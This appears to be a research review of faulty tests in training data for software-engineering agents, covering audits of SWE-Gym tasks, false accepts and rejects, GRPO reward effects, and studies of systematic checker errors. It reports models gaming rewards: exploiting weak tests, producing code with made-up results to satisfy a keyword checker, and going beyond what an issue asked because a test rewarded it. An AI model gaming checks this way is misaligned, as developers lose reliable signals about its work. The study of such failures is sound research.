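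The researchers removed the tasks they couldn't repair and released the remaining 1,087 as SWE-Gym-Verified. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, so applying it to all of SWE-Universe would cost over $1 million. A cheaper audit that doesn't run any code might be enough, since Claude's first ratings, made this way, matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's matched on 95%. However, the same models also produced the final verdicts, and nobody has tested whether training on the cheaper ratings works as well.

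### Unsolved tasks and wrong patches

In the study, Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task eight times. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those it never solved had an unrepaired test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A task that a model never solves may therefore have a faulty test, though developers often assume the task is too hard and drop it.

The gap also appears in the human labels that Wang, Xu and He collected for *PAIChecker* (61% against 21%), not just in the models' opinions. The tasks also differed in later training, where unsolved tasks that the audit rejected still earned almost no reward (0.8%), while those it kept earned 7.6%.

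False accepts were common at every level of difficulty. The researchers collected 1,854 different patches that passed the tests on audited tasks and confirmed that 26.1% were wrong. They confirmed a patch as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script showed the fault by producing the same output for the original code and the reference fix but a different output for the patch.

This rule detects only regressions, so it misses a patch that fixes only half of the reported bug. Another 37.3% of the patches remained undetermined, so the true share of false accepts is probably higher than 26.1%. However, when two human checkers reviewed 15 confirmed false accepts, one judged only 10 of the patches to be wrong and the other only 12.

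### Eight attempts at one task

Whether a wrong reward affects training depends on the other attempts at the same task, because a group whose rewards are all equal gives GRPO no training signal. In this invented example, six of eight attempts are correct.

| What the tests do | Rewards | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| reject all eight attempts | eight 0s | none |
| accept only two of the correct attempts | two 1s, six 0s | strengthens whatever sets those two apart |
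| accept the correct attempts and one wrong one | seven 1s, one 0 | strengthens the wrong attempt along with the correct ones |
| accept all eight attempts | eight 1s | none |

The second row closely resembles a task for pandas, a data analysis library. The issue calls for a warning when users pass JSON text directly to a function, but doesn't specify the wording. The hidden test requires the exact sentence that the pandas developers chose.

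In one group of eight, every attempt added a warning. Two used the developers' sentence and passed, while four failed only because of the wording. The standard GRPO formula gives each pass an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The study used a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes but not the signs. Training therefore made the model more likely to reproduce a sentence it presumably remembered from a later version of pandas, and less likely to write four fixes that were just as good.

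When tests reject nearly every attempt, the model usually learns nothing, as another Moto task shows. The issue asks for results from one function to be split into pages, but a test also requires this for a second function. Of 40 attempts in five groups, 30 did what the issue asked and failed only that test. Four groups earned no reward, so the model learned nothing from them. In the fifth, the single rewarded attempt was the only one that had changed the second function, so the reward encouraged the model to do more than the user had asked.

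The study counted how often each kind of task produced mixed rewards in three training runs.

| Tasks with unrepaired false rejects | Share of training tasks | Share of groups with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved before training | 16.6% | 19.5% |

Dropping never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups from faulty tasks. The filter selects tasks by how often they are solved, regardless of why attempts fail, so it keeps nearly all the errors that influence the model.

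Some attempts on a faulty task fail for good reasons, so a mixed group on such a task isn't always misleading. The researchers disabled the flagged assertions on 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks and reran the tests on attempts that had earned no reward. Of these attempts, 30% now passed, and 26 of the 49 mixed groups contained at least one of them. The faulty assertions had therefore changed the rewards in about half of the groups that the model learned from on these tasks.

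### Training on audited tasks

To see if the audit produces better models, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets had nearly the same difficulty and shared 314 tasks. The third set replaced the never-solved tasks in the original set with ones the model sometimes solved. The fourth added model-written tests to the audited set to catch false accepts.

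The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved on two benchmarks with human-written tests.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with additional tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because there were only three runs for each set of tasks. Some original runs beat some audited runs on a single benchmark, but every audited run gained more than every original run on the average of the two.

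Replacing the never-solved tasks brought no overall gain over the original set, but this result depends on one run that did badly on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set would score slightly higher than the original. The audited set's lead over the filtered set is more robust, staying at 1.6 points or more whichever single run is left out.

Training on the filtered set also produced the highest reward (60.6%, compared with 57.8% for the audited set and 52.1% for the original). A developer who chose a dataset by its training reward would have picked the wrong one, because that reward comes from the same tests whose quality is in question.

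Fewer misleading rewards could explain the audited set's advantage, or its never-solved tasks may be hard but fair, so the model can learn from them once it improves. Those tasks produced 6.9% of the mixed groups, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also provides little evidence about the effect of repairing issues, because only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue.

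### Tests against wrong patches

The additional tests made no detectable difference. Performance fell 0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and rose 1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, both well within the variation between runs.

The new tests made the rewards stricter, lowering the average training reward by about 13 points on the tasks that had them. But the reward fell by about as much when the researchers ran the new tests on patches from models that had trained without them. Training with the new tests raised the model's rate of passing them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points in the two runs where the researchers could compare.

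One reason may be that the new tests caught only a quarter of the false accepts. They covered 143 of the 512 tasks, partly because the researchers, to avoid new false rejects, kept a test only if it accepted the reference fix and at least one other patch not known to be wrong. On many tasks, every passing patch except the reference fix was a confirmed false accept, so no test could meet this condition. The method therefore often added no tests to the tasks where wrong patches were most common.

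Benchmark scores would also understate the improvement, because some wrong patches pass the benchmarks' tests too. A model that stopped writing such patches might not score any higher.

Liu and colleagues did find a gain from stronger tests. In Arctic-SWE, they examined 17,861 tasks from three collections that had all passed the before-and-after check. People wrote many of the tests, although the paper is inconsistent about one collection, Scale-SWE, whose tests it attributes to developers in one passage and to an agent in another. A judge agent running Qwen3.8-27B wrote plausible wrong patches and unusual correct ones, then ran each task's own tests on them. It found that 30% of the tasks gave full reward to a wrong patch and 17.6% had overly strict tests.

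For the tasks with weak tests, an agent running the same model tightened the assertions or wrote new tests. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps, while the best score through step 350 for the model trained with the original tests was 55.5%.

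Each version ran only once, but the gap is larger than the roughly two points by which Liu and colleagues' repeated runs typically differed. The comparison is also cleaner than their test of filtering, which compared a set of approved tasks with a set made up mostly of rejected ones. The approved set did better, but that test probably exaggerates the benefit of filtering an ordinary mixture of tasks.

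The two studies strengthened tests in different ways. Every task in Arctic-SWE's comparison started with weak tests, whereas only 28% of the tasks in SWE-Gym-Verified's training set got new ones. The new tests also caught different faults. SWE-Gym-Verified's tests only detect damage to existing behaviour, because the original code has to pass them. In two of Arctic-SWE's collections, 84% of the added tests failed on the original code, so they mostly checked whether the patch fixed the bug. A model that has to fix bugs completely is more likely to do well on a bug-fixing benchmark.

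Arctic-SWE's stronger tests may have wrongly rejected some correct patches. The tests had to accept the reference fix and reject the buggy code, but the agent didn't have to try them on other correct patches. By step 250, the model had fully mastered 29.0% of its tasks with the stronger tests, compared with 40.9% with the original ones. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap as false mastery under the original tests. Some of it could also come from the new tests rejecting correct patches, although the better benchmark score suggests that the stronger tests helped overall.

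### Random and systematic errors

Theory offers some guidance on when wrong rewards matter. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a simplified version of GRPO in which the errors are random. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes a wrong solution. In their simplest case, it changes over training time $t$ according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

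Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. $J$ is the discriminative power of the whole test suite, which is the share of correct solutions that pass minus the share of wrong ones that pass. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero, and errors slow learning without changing where it ends. With $J = 0.5$, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would without errors. If $J$ is negative, the model gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues confirmed this pattern by adding random errors to the rewards for Python exercises.

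However, errors in real tests are not random. If the four attempts with different wording in the pandas group were correct and the last two were wrong, $J$ is 2/6 − 0, or about 0.33, and the theory predicts slow but successful learning. But the test rejects the same wordings every time, so the model can increase its reward by learning the one sentence it accepts. The model could then solve this task perfectly but have learned little that helps with other tasks.

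In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and deliberately added systematic errors to a perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with the perfect checker. Even rejecting every answer in English only delayed learning, as one model switched to Chinese.

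Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, the model stopped improving once nearly everything it wrote earned a reward. Accepting any answer that contained the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. When the word was "python", the model began writing code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

The overall error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided checker pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

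These results seem to conflict with SWE-Gym-Verified, where removing false rejects helped and catching some false accepts did not. One explanation is that a model can learn to avoid a forbidden format because the same rule applies to every problem. In bug-fixing tasks, each faulty test requires a different unstated detail, so the model has no general rule to learn. False rejects may therefore do more harm in software than in arithmetic.

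The false accepts in SWE-Gym-Verified also didn't share a single easy trick, such as adding a word. On the 143 tasks that got new tests, the share of passing patches those tests would have rejected stayed at about 19% throughout training, so the model wasn't producing wrong patches of the kind they could detect at an increasing rate. But those runs lasted only 80 steps. *The Verification Horizon* reports that models learn to exploit weak tests during training, so false accepts could do more harm in longer runs.
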